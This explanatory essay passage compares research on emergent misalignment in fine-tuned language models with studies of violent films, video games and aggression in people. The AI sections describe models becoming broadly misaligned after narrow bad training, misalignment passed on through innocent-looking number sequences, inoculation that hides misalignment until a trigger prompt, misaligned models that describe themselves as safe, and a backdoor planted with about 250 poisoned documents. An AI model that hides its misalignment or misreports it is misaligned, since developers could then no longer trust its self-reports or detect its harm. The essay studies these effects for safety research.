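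Another model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment but was still reasonably coherent. GPT-4o never gave such answers before fine-tuning and gave them 20 per cent of the time afterwards. That figure comes from eight questions the researchers had selected. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent, as Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The effect was larger in the more capable GPT-4.1, at about 50 per cent, and nearly absent in weaker models.

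Betley and colleagues compared the insecure-code models with models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The models trained to comply did so, but did not show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code models typically still refused openly harmful requests but gave harmful answers to innocent questions, so the training had not simply removed their restraint.

Training data without code can have the same effect. The researchers told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue nearly 15,000 number sequences, and its continuations often included numbers such as 666 and 911. They then deleted the instruction and fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4o on the sequences. This copy also gave misaligned answers, mostly when a question had a format similar to the training data. Other researchers have produced misalignment rates of up to 40 per cent by training models on bad advice about medicine, finance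 or extreme sports.

Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a base model, so post-training is not necessary for it. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the base model answered every question with code, so the researchers put their questions inside a small web program. Its rate of misaligned answers was high but hard to interpret. For example, one answer was a line of code that makes a browser display "join my cult", which is both a security flaw and arguably a sign of misalignment.

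### When the user asks for the flaw

The most informative control used the same insecure code, but the user explicitly asked for code with security flaws, for example to use in a class. This training did not produce similar misalignment. Betley and colleagues therefore proposed that the effect depends on the assistant's apparent intention, not just on what it writes.

The persona selection model makes the same prediction, as a small example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a well-meaning assistant puts an unrequested flaw in 1 per cent of its programs and a malicious one in 50 per cent. If a teacher asks for a flaw, both supply it 90 per cent of the time. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of these probabilities:

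unrequested flaw: P(flaw | malicious) / P(flaw | well-meaning) = 0.50 / 0.01 = 50

requested flaw: P(flaw | malicious) / P(flaw | well-meaning) = 0.90 / 0.90 = 1

Each unrequested flaw is strong evidence that the assistant is malicious. Even 6,000 requested flaws should not change how the model represents the Assistant, because a flaw the user asked for is no evidence either way.

This result is compatible with Enkhbayar's finding that warnings around insecure code did little to stop a model from writing it. Enkhbayar measured whether the model learned to write insecure code, while Betley and colleagues measured what else changed. The context of an act can make little difference to whether a model learns it and still affect how much the model's other behavior changes.

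Inoculation prompting uses the same idea as a remedy. When developers have to train a model on examples that contain bad behaviour, they add an instruction that asks for this behaviour, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. The bad behaviour then looks like obedience to an unusual request and is weaker evidence about how the assistant normally behaves. Anthropic compares this to learning to play a bully rather than to be one. Models tend to associate harmful text with the warning before it, which is a drawback in pretraining but useful here, because the behaviour becomes associated with an instruction that users are unlikely to give.

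Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, report that inoculation reduced misaligned answers in one of their models from 4.75 per cent to zero. Nadaf tested inoculation on the first step of training. An instruction that made the bad behaviour unsurprising made that step shift the model less towards misaligned answers, while scrambled text of the same length had about a tenth of the effect. Nadaf did not continue this training to see how the trained model would behave.

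An inoculated model that gives few misaligned answers may still give more when a prompt resembles the training instruction. Dubiński and colleagues reported in 2026 that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment until such a prompt triggers it. Developers who test an inoculated model only with ordinary prompts could miss it.

Misalignment can also spread through data that show no recognisable intent. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the insecure code and had the resulting model generate number sequences. They deleted every sequence that contained any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 187, the section of California's penal code on murder. Training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned, although a person reading them would see no sign of malice. Developers therefore can't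 assume that data are safe just because they look innocent, even though intent had a clear effect in the classroom experiment.

### Directions that were there before the training

Nadaf asked why training a model on one subject should affect its answers about others. One possibility is that the model already represents what kind of person is speaking, and bad examples change this representation. Another is that the weight changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect other behaviour.

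Nadaf looked for a representation of the speaker in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an openly available model from Alibaba, before any training on bad examples. The model processed the same reply twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction describing the speaker as cautious. Because the reply was identical, any difference in the activations came from the description. Nadaf repeated this with many replies and kept the four main directions of difference for each of four subjects, including code and sports. The directions for different subjects overlapped about 657 times as much as random directions would. Most of what they shared was distinct from differences in writing style.

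Nadaf then removed this set of directions from the model's activations throughout a fine-tuning run on bad advice. In a separate test, Nadaf added it to the activations of a model that had received no such training. If h is the list of activations at one point in the text, the two operations are

removal: h′ = h − U(Uᵀh)

addition: h′ = h + αv

The columns of U are perpendicular arrows of length 1 that span the directions to be removed. The arrow v lies along the persona directions, and α sets the size of the push. These were the results:

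| Treatment | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7 |
| The same, with persona directions removed during training | 0.0 |
| The same, with random directions removed during training | 27.5 |
| No fine-tuning, persona directions added at the highest usable strength | 45.4 |
| No fine-tuning, a random direction added at the same strength | 0.0 |

The comparison with random directions makes this good evidence that the persona directions matter. They existed before the bad training, and adding them was enough to misalign an otherwise well-behaved model. This fits the first explanation, in which fine-tuning uses an existing representation of what sort of person is speaking.

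But the removal also prevented the model from learning the bad advice it was training on, and a measure of that learning fell from 0.90 to zero. Nadaf therefore can't tell whether it eliminated a tendency towards misalignment or the ability to represent any bad character. Removing the directions only after fine-tuning eliminated just 36 per cent of the misalignment, so either the finished model has other ways of expressing it or the later removal was weaker. Because Nadaf found the directions in a model that had already gone through post-training, the experiment can't show whether pretraining created them.

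The classroom control also failed in this model. In Nadaf's own fine-tuning runs, models trained on unrequested flaws gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and models trained on the classroom version did so 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time. The first training step pushed slightly harder towards misaligned answers when the flaws were unrequested, but a step on ordinary chat pushed harder than either. Intent made a large difference in GPT-4o but had no such effect on this smaller model's answers.

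### Villains in blogs and fan pages

If a model learned about reckless or cruel characters before fine-tuning, it presumably did so from text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what kind of text. They studied four openly available models with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into many features, each active in only a small share of texts.

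For each model, the researchers fine-tuned one copy on subtly harmful advice and another on good advice about the same subject. In the copies trained on harmful advice, features connected with sarcasm, manipulation and "uncensored" AI characters were more active, while those connected with refusal, empathy and being an assistant were less active. The researchers then strengthened individual features in the copies trained on good advice. Most of the features they chose had no notable effect, but about a fifth caused misalignment. The feature with the largest effect, in Google's Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning on harmful advice.

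Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that activated the harmful features most strongly. Many described villains, domination or manipulation, often in blogs, opinion posts and fan pages about fictional characters. Some features responded instead to a tone, such as mockery, in documents on many subjects. This suggests that such documents helped create the features, but a document can activate a feature it did not help create. The models' training data are also secret, so the researchers searched a public collection instead.

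They also tested whether such documents could cause emergent misalignment. They generated a user question for each document and used the document, with the web clutter removed, as the assistant's reply. Gemma 3 27B fine-tuned on these pairs gave misaligned answers at most 4.6 per cent of the time, and in that run 32 per cent of all answers were incoherent. When another model wrote new questions and replies inspired by the same documents, misaligned answers reached 10.4 per cent, and fewer than 10 per cent of answers were incoherent. With replies inspired by randomly chosen documents, only 4.0 per cent of answers were misaligned. So the villainous content mattered, but it had a clear effect only after a model had rewritten it as a typical assistant's reply.

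A blog post about a tyrant is unlike an assistant's answer to a question, so training on it may teach a model to write like a blog without teaching it much about how an assistant behaves. Vetter and colleagues suggest that machine-written replies teach the model to play the assistant as a character it has already learned. They could not tell whether the format of the replies or their machine-written style was responsible. Betley and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which incorrect answers written by people caused broad misalignment, but again with incoherence. Ordinary human-written text has therefore not yet produced broad misalignment with as little incoherence as synthetic examples have.

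### The same data, trained differently

Whether a model becomes broadly misaligned can depend on how researchers fine-tune it. Many use a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights W unchanged and trains two narrow matrices whose product is added to them:

new weights = W + BA

If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, full fine-tuning can change 25 million numbers. If B and A are 32 numbers wide, LoRA can change only 320,000. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code with both methods. The model gave misaligned answers 3.4 per cent of the time after LoRA and 0.3 per cent after full fine-tuning.

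Their explanation is that when a training method can make only limited changes to a model, it may be easier to strengthen an existing bad persona than to learn exactly when to write insecure code. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the narrow task without the persona. It still isn't safe, since full fine-tuning on bad medical advice also produced broad misalignment, at a rate of about 24 per cent.

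When Drake and Eberstadt tried to prevent this by pushing the model's activations away from the bad persona during training, the rate rose to about 50 per cent with three different random seeds. Nadaf's treatment, by contrast, removed the persona directions without pushing the model the opposite way. The results probably differed because training compensated for the push, and the compensation remained after the researchers stopped pushing. Training against an internal direction may therefore be unsafe even when that direction strongly affects behaviour.

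### Harmful models that describe themselves as safe

A change of character should affect how a model describes itself as well as how it behaves. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad examples. They asked each model 350 questions, ten times each, and counted how often at least one of the ten answers was harmful. They also gave each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled more.

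| Training examples | Questions with at least one harmful answer (%) | Chose the misaligned description (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical or sports advice | 87 to 93 | 96 to 100 |
| Insecure code | 65 | 0 |
| Security advice | 97 | 0 |
| Legal advice | 92 | 0 |

The financial, medical and sports models behaved badly and described themselves that way. The other three also behaved badly but always chose the description of a safe AI. In another test, each model was given one of its own answers and an alternative, and had to pick the one it would be more likely to give. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 97 per cent of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14 per cent of the time when it was very harmful.

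People can also behave badly and think well of themselves, so this inconsistency doesn't show that the models have nothing like a character. But it does mean that narrow training doesn't always produce the same bad character, and that asking a model whether it is misaligned is an unreliable test. When the researchers asked in other ways, the three models that chose the safe description rated themselves as somewhat more misaligned than the original model, so their self-descriptions had evidently changed too, though much less than their behaviour.

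### Is it just generalisation?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that talk of evil personas makes the effect sound more mysterious than it is. They say fine-tuning changes a model's answers most for prompts that resemble the training examples, as one would expect of any learning. To test this, they used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 prompts was from the average training prompt, then scored how evil the fine-tuned model's answers were. Across 12 combinations of models and training data, the average correlation was −0.73, meaning that answers tended to be less evil for prompts farther from the training average. That figure uses the layer with the best result in each network, though the pattern held in many other layers.

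The format of the training data also had a large effect. The researchers rewrote bad medical advice as computer functions, for example, and insecure code as advice. Such changes kept the content the same but reduced misaligned answers by 52.5 per cent on average.

Li, Dai and colleagues also question whether different kinds of bad training activate the same evil character. In the Olmo model, the internal directions associated with bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of about zero. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3 per cent. This contradicts Nadaf less than it may seem to, because the models Nadaf found to be alike had all been trained on bad advice and none on code.

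Finally, the researchers compared fine-tuned models with models they had only instructed to be evil. If fine-tuning had installed a general evil persona, the two should have behaved alike. In the instructed models, the correlation between distance from the training data and how evil the answers were averaged close to zero (−0.08), but it varied widely between models. In Olmo it was −0.66 for the instructed model and −0.65 for the fine-tuned one, while the instructed Gemma model showed a strong positive correlation.

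These results are strong evidence against the idea that narrow training replaces the assistant with a villain who is equally bad everywhere, but they don't rule out character as part of the explanation. Distance predicts where harmful answers will appear, but not why training on insecure code leads to praise for dictators instead of, say, careless mistakes in arithmetic. The main experiments also didn't include the classroom version of the insecure code, in which the code stays the same and only the apparent intention changes. A theory about what sort of assistant would write such code directly predicts that the apparent intention matters. The two explanations are compatible if a character is a tendency that is stronger in some contexts than in others, as it is in people.

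### Practising harm and reading about it

In all these experiments, the bad examples were replies that the assistant was supposed to give. Vetter and colleagues computed the loss only on the assistant's words, as did Drake and Eberstadt. The human counterpart is someone who secretly sabotages thousands of customers, not someone who watches a film about a saboteur. A programmer who planted ten flaws every working day would need more than two years to plant 6,000, and by then we might well expect his character to have changed somewhat.

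An assistant's character can shift on far less evidence than a person's. In one of Nadaf's experiments, training on about 230,000 tokens of bad examples, roughly the length of two novels, led to misaligned answers 27 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for the same amount of harmless text. An adult who spent a few weeks writing that much bad advice might become cynical about the work, but would be unlikely to start recommending crimes to strangers. The shift can also be easier to reverse in an assistant. Betley and colleagues describe work in which further training on a smaller number of good examples greatly reduced the misalignment, even when those examples were about a different subject.

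The evidence that the implied intention matters more than the act is strong for GPT-4o and mixed for smaller models. It is also about the intention of the assistant, whose replies the model is learning to produce. A cruel character in a pretraining document implies much less about the assistant, so pretraining on such documents may have only a small effect.

The models in *Alignment Pretraining* allow a rough comparison. Fine-tuning on harmful advice affected them far more broadly than bad examples spread through pretraining did. Timing may explain part of the difference, because fine-tuning comes last. But it can't explain all of it, because Vetter and colleagues introduced human-written documents about villains just as late, where the assistant's replies would normally go, and did not get a model that was both coherent and broadly misaligned.

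## Violent films and same-night assaults: effects that depend on a viewer's life

Harmful text can affect a language model through training, which changes its weights, or as part of its current input. A violent film can also affect people by keeping them from doing other things while they watch. Dahl and DellaVigna (2009), in *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?*, found that this can matter more than anything viewers learn from the film. On days when more Americans went to see violent films, the police recorded fewer assaults.

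### Ten years of weekends

The economists Dahl and DellaVigna combined cinema takings from 1995 to 2004 with police records of assaults and threats. Volunteers at a film website had scored each film's violence from 0 to 10. The economists classed films scoring 8 or more as strongly violent (e.g. *Hannibal*), those scoring 5 to 7 as mildly violent (e.g. *Spider-Man*), and the rest as non-violent (e.g. *Runaway Bride*). Up to 12 million people watched strongly violent films on some weekends, and hardly anyone did on others. The police records covered nearly 2.3 million incidents over 1,563 Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays, but excluded the country's largest cities.

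The researchers estimated this equation:

log(assaults) = b₁ × strongly violent audience + b₂ × mildly violent audience + b₃ × non-violent audience + controls

With audiences in millions, each b is roughly the proportional change in assaults for every extra million viewers.

When the researchers controlled only for the year, an extra million viewers of strongly violent films went with about 3 per cent more assaults. But assaults also rose with the audience for non-violent films, which suggests another cause. Studios release big films in summer and around holidays, when assaults are more common. After the researchers controlled for the season, the day of the week and holidays, larger audiences for strongly violent films went with fewer assaults. Weather could still have skewed this result, since more people go to the cinema and fewer are out on the streets when it rains. The researchers added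 controls for the weather, and used each film's audience on the following weekend to predict its audience on the day they were studying, which removes the influence of anything peculiar to that day.

| Type of film | Change in assaults per million viewers, 6 p.m. to midnight (%) | Midnight to 6 a.m. (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly violent | −1.30 | −1.92 |
| Mildly violent | −1.09 | −2.05 |
| Non-violent | −0.63 | −0.60 |

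The figures for non-violent films could be due to chance. Violent films made little difference to assaults before 6 p.m., when few people are in cinemas. Assaults did not rise on the following Monday and Tuesday or over the next three weeks, so people were not just postponing their fights.

### The cinema instead of the bar

Dahl and DellaVigna's explanation for the evening result is that violent people were in the cinema, where it is hard to assault anyone. Suppose that going to a film takes up half the evening. A million viewers are about one in 300 Americans, so if violent people were no more likely than others to go, the share of assaults prevented would be

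0.5 × 1/300 ≈ 0.17 per cent

The actual fall of 1.3 per cent is nearly eight times as large, so violent people would have to be nearly eight times as common in the audience as in the population. Household spending diaries partly support this, showing that single men under 30 were about three times as likely as the average household to go to a strongly violent film. But the diaries covered only about four such men a day, and the rest of the nearly eightfold difference would have to come from differences among young men that the diaries did not record.

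Films popular with young men also tended to reduce assaults more, even when the films were not violent. Evening assaults fell by 0.9 per cent per million viewers for the non-violent films that young men liked most, such as *Austin Powers in Goldmember*, compared with about 0.4 per cent for other non-violent films. These estimates are imprecise, but they fit the idea that a film's effect depends on its audience as well as its content.

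Assaults fell even further after midnight, when the viewers had left the cinema. Dahl and DellaVigna think this was mainly because viewers drank less, since almost no American cinema sold alcohol. The fall was about 1.5 times as large for assaults that involved alcohol or drugs as for others. It was also two to three times as large among offenders aged 21 to 24, who could drink legally, as among those aged 17 to 20. Direct evidence that people drank less on those evenings was inconclusive.

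None of this means that violent films calm people down. What the researchers measured is a difference:

effect of going to a film = violence after the film − violence after what the viewer would otherwise have done

Laboratory experiments remove the second term by showing everyone a film. To estimate the first term from their own data, Dahl and DellaVigna used the fact that strongly violent films attract more young men than mildly violent ones. If only the make-up of the audience mattered, strongly violent films should have reduced night-time assaults by 3.09 per cent per million viewers, but assaults fell by only 1.92 per cent. The 1.17-point difference may be the increase in aggression that laboratory experiments find. This is weak evidence, because the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08) and the calculation assumes that violent people choose films much as young men do. Dahl and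 DellaVigna also note that a man might see the milder film with his girlfriend and the more violent one with his drinking companions.

By one estimate, violent films prevented about 1,000 assaults on an average weekend. That national figure may hide large local differences. *Advertising, Movies and Crime* describes an analysis of separate local markets, in which violent films reduced violent crime in some places, increased it in others and made no clear difference elsewhere. This could happen if what people would do instead of going to the cinema varies from place to place.

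### A learner with no evenings

Violent films reduced assaults mainly by keeping viewers away from places like bars for the evening. Neither this effect nor the second term of the equation has a counterpart in a language model. Training on a violent story doesn't keep the model from doing something else, and after training it can answer many users at the same time.

The closest equivalent in language model training is a fixed training budget, in which each harmful page replaces another page. But the harmful page replaces only other text, which researchers can choose. They can also avoid the substitution altogether, as Li and colleagues did by keeping the amount of clean text constant while they added 4chan posts.

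The policy implications differ too. Dahl and DellaVigna expect that restricting violent films would increase violent crime in the short run, because viewers would do something more dangerous instead, such as going out drinking. Deleting harmful pages from a model's training data can have drawbacks, but this kind of substitution is not one of them.

### Choosing what to watch

Violent people tend to choose violent films, which researchers call self-selection. In pretraining, however, developers choose the dataset, so a model that has become good at producing cruel text can't seek out more of it. Later training by reward is a partial exception, because the model then learns from its own attempts. If it often tries to cheat and the reward doesn't penalise this, it gets more practice at cheating than a model that tries less often.

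It is difficult to tell whether violent games make people aggressive or aggressive people prefer violent games. Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2024), in *Does violence in video games impact aggression and empathy?*, tried to separate the two by surveying 3,010 Czech adolescents up to four times, six months apart. They used independent ratings of the games the adolescents said they played most. Those who generally played more violent games tended to be more physically aggressive, with a correlation of 0.24. But when adolescents played more violent games than they usually did, their aggression six months later did not change significantly.

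Aggression had an inconsistent effect on later gaming. Adolescents whose physical aggression had risen by the third survey played more violent games by the fourth, but those with unusually high aggression in the first survey played fewer by the second. Only 1,052 adolescents took part in the last survey. *Best Practice Procedures in Longitudinal Research of Violent Media Effects* (2026) criticises the amount of missing data, the measures and the complexity of the statistical model. Yet its reanalysis of the same data also found that adolescents who played more violent games tended to be more aggressive than others, while the association within the same person over time was negative. Neither analysis found that adolescents became more aggressive after playing violent games more than usual.

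### Arousal, repetition and company

Many laboratory experiments test people minutes after they have seen violence, while they may still be physically worked up. Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018), in *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, think the short-term effects found this way are mostly priming, in which a violent scene briefly brings related thoughts to mind. They therefore tested people before and after a long period of violent gaming. Lacko and colleagues cite the results as consistent with their own.

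A model has no body, and changes to its weights last until further training alters them. The closest counterpart to priming is the effect of text in the model's current input. In *Story Imprinting*, an insult could make a trained model give harmful advice for the rest of a conversation without changing its weights. A laboratory effect that fades within the hour is therefore more like the effect of a prompt than the effect of training.

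Psychologists also expect people to react less to violence after seeing a lot of it, an effect they call desensitisation. Lacko and colleagues found no sign that violent games reduced adolescents' empathy. The reanalysis found that adolescents became somewhat worse at understanding other people's feelings, but not at sharing them.

Repetition also weakens a model's response to a text, in a purely mathematical sense. To produce probabilities, a language model first gives every candidate token a score. The strength with which training pushes up the score of the token that actually came next is

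1 − p(actual next token)

Training pushes a model that gave the token a probability of 0.1 nine times as hard as one that gave it 0.9. A familiar insult changes the weights less than a surprising one only because the model has already learned to predict it, not because the model has stopped objecting to anything. Having learned to predict the insult also makes the model more likely to produce it in a similar context.

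A better counterpart to desensitisation would be a decline in whatever makes a model resist harmful requests. Vetter and colleagues observed a similar decline in the activity of features connected with refusal and empathy. However, they had trained their models to produce harmful advice, not just exposed them to it, so the experiment does not show that repeated exposure would have the same effect.

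Family and friends influence both what children watch and how aggressive they are, and researchers cannot study a child without those effects. A model in pretraining has no family or friends, but other models can influence it if developers train it on their output. In one experiment, training a model on number sequences from a misaligned model made it misaligned too. Researchers can remove this influence by leaving such output out of the training data.

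### The dispute over violent games

Psychologists have argued for decades about how much violent video games increase aggression, and meta-analyses have not settled the matter. *Violent video game effects on aggression, empathy, and prosocial behavior* (2010) and *Video games do affect social outcomes* (2014) both concluded that the games are harmful. Christopher Ferguson, a prominent critic of that conclusion, found much smaller effects across studies of children and adolescents in *Do Angry Birds Make for Angry Children?* (2015).

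Two later meta-analyses included only studies that followed people over time. Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018), in *Metaanalysis of the relationship between violent video game play and physical aggression over time*, concluded that violent games predict later aggression. Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth aggressive behaviour?*, concluded that the evidence does not support a substantial link.

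| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Average coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| *Violent video game effects on aggression, empathy, and prosocial behavior* | Experiments, surveys and long-term studies | About 0.20, according to Lacko and colleagues |
| *Video games do affect social outcomes* | 98 studies, 36,965 people | About 0.20, according to Lacko and colleagues |
| *Do Angry Birds Make for Angry Children?* | 101 studies | 0.06 |
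| Prescott and colleagues | 24 long-term studies, over 17,000 people | 0.106, or 0.078 with all available controls |
| Drummond and colleagues | 28 long-term samples, about 21,000 people | 0.059, or 0.012 in studies with better methods |

The coefficients are standardised, so a value of 0.078 means that people whose violent game play was one standard deviation higher were later 0.078 standard deviations more aggressive, after allowing for the controls.

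Part of the disagreement is about those controls. Boys play more violent games than girls and are also more physically aggressive, so a simple correlation between gaming and aggression partly reflects the difference between the sexes. Ferguson used coefficients that adjust for such factors. *The Limited Informativeness of Meta-Analyses of Media Effects* (2015) calls this choice unjustified. Controls can remove too much. If a game makes a boy hostile and he then quarrels with his parents, controlling for family conflict hides some of the harm.

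Drummond and colleagues gave each study a point for each of six good practices, such as using a standard measure of aggression and not asking players to rate the violence of their own games. Studies with more points found smaller effects. The average effect was 0.114 in papers that cited no evidence against their own hypothesis and 0.032 in the others. Drummond and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers' expectations influenced the results, although a list of references is only indirect evidence of bias. They also report that Prescott and colleagues recorded larger effects for some studies than the original papers reported, but acknowledge that the original researchers may have supplied extra analyses.

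Researchers disagree about how large an effect must be to matter. Drummond and colleagues decided in advance not to count any effect below 0.10 as support for a meaningful link. One of their reviewers argued for a threshold of about 0.04 and another for about 0.2. Their average effect was 0.059, which would have counted as support under the first reviewer's threshold. Ferguson told Scientific American that Prescott and colleagues "don't find much", while another researcher quoted there called media violence a risk factor worth attention.

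According to the Association for Psychological Science's *More Common Ground Than Conflict in Video Game Data*, Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele argued in 2019 that the competing video game meta-analyses mostly agree on a consistent but small harmful effect. *Divergent meta-analyses do not present uniform evidence* replied that Mathur and VanderWeele were wrong to treat the meta-analyses as equally sound.

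Small effects also make conflicting results likely. *The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression* (2019) notes that some studies are likely to find nothing if the typical effect is not large. A study needs only about 200 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20, but about 2,200 for a correlation of 0.06. The long-term studies, which give the best evidence on lasting effects, suggest that any such effect on the average player is small and possibly zero.

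There is less evidence about abusive text, which is closer to what Li and colleagues gave their models. *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (2025) identified 43 possible effects of exposure to hate but found only one study each for 19 of them.

### Why the coefficients do not carry over

Even a precise coefficient for people would not tell a developer how much harmful text changes a language model. A correlation depends on how much people differ for other reasons as well as on the size of the effect. If those other reasons are unrelated to gaming, then

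r = b × s_x / √(b² × s_x² + s_e²)

Here b is the effect of one weekly hour of violent gaming, s_x is the standard deviation of weekly hours, and s_e is the standard deviation of aggression due to everything else.

Suppose each weekly hour of gaming adds 0.1 points to an aggression score and s_x is 5 hours. If s_e is 5 points, the correlation is about 0.10. If s_e is 0.5 points, the correlation is about 0.71, even though each hour has the same effect. The first case resembles children, who differ in temperament, family and much else. The second is more like copies of one language model whose training differed only in the harmful text. Their behaviour could correlate almost perfectly with the amount of harmful text even if that text made very little difference.

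There is also no way to convert an hour of gaming into a number of tokens. Some or all of the correlation in people may come from other differences between them rather than from the games.

### Training the same model twice

Researchers can compare groups of children who do and don't watch violent films, or use natural variation as Dahl and DellaVigna did, but they can't observe how a particular child would have turned out otherwise. They can come much closer with a language model. They can start two copies from the same weights, train them on the same text in the same order except for one change, and compare the results without having to control for outside factors such as rain or holidays.

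The main difficulty is cost. Training also involves chance, for example in the initial weights and the order of the documents, so one pair of runs can't show whether another pair would differ in the same way. If s is the estimated standard deviation between runs with the same data, the difference between two groups of n runs has a standard error of

s × √(2/n)

Li and colleagues had two runs for each mixture, so the difference between two mixtures must exceed about 4.3s to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. With 20 runs in each group, a difference of about 0.64s is enough. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could repeat their training 20 times because they were fine-tuning a model on a small dataset. Tice and colleagues, who pretrained much larger models on hundreds of billions of tokens, trained each version once.

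A well-controlled result may also apply only to models of a certain size. Sensitivity to reliable and unreliable tags first became noticeable at about a billion weights, and training on insecure code had a much larger effect on GPT-4.1 than on weaker models. Psychologists face a similar problem when generalising from students to children, but a developer may have to generalise from a model with one billion weights to one hundreds of times larger.

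### A percentage or a number of documents

For people, the dose of violent media usually means hours of viewing or play. Drummond and colleagues found slightly smaller effects in studies that followed people for longer. If the effects built up over time, they should have been larger in those studies.

For language models, researchers often give the dose as a percentage of the training text, which can be misleading. Alexandra Souly and colleagues reported in 2025 that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each document contained a rare trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and the trained models produced gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only about 0.00016 per cent of its data. A developer who looked only at that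 percentage would have expected the larger model to be much safer than the smaller one.

A fixed number of documents was probably enough because the trigger phrase appeared nowhere else, so no other text taught the models a different continuation. But what a model learns about rudeness from abusive threads competes with billions of tokens of ordinary conversation that show how people reply to each other. The percentage may therefore matter more for a general disposition than for a response to a rare phrase.

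The experiments on harmful text have not settled this. When Li and colleagues raised the share of 4chan text from 0 to 25 per cent, they raised the number of posts too. Timing also complicates the question, because in *Alignment Pretraining*, bad examples that made up about 1 per cent of the text had far less effect when spread throughout training than a smaller number had at the end.

Separating number from share would take at least three kinds of training run, each repeated several times with the harmful documents spread evenly:

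| Run | Harmful documents | Total training text |
|---|---|---|
| A | n | N |
| B | n | 2N |
| C | 2n | 2N |

If A and B behave alike and C is worse, the number of harmful documents matters. If A and C behave alike and B is better, the share matters. B and C would also have more ordinary training than A, so the researchers would need versions of all three without the harmful documents to show how much of the difference came from the extra ordinary training.
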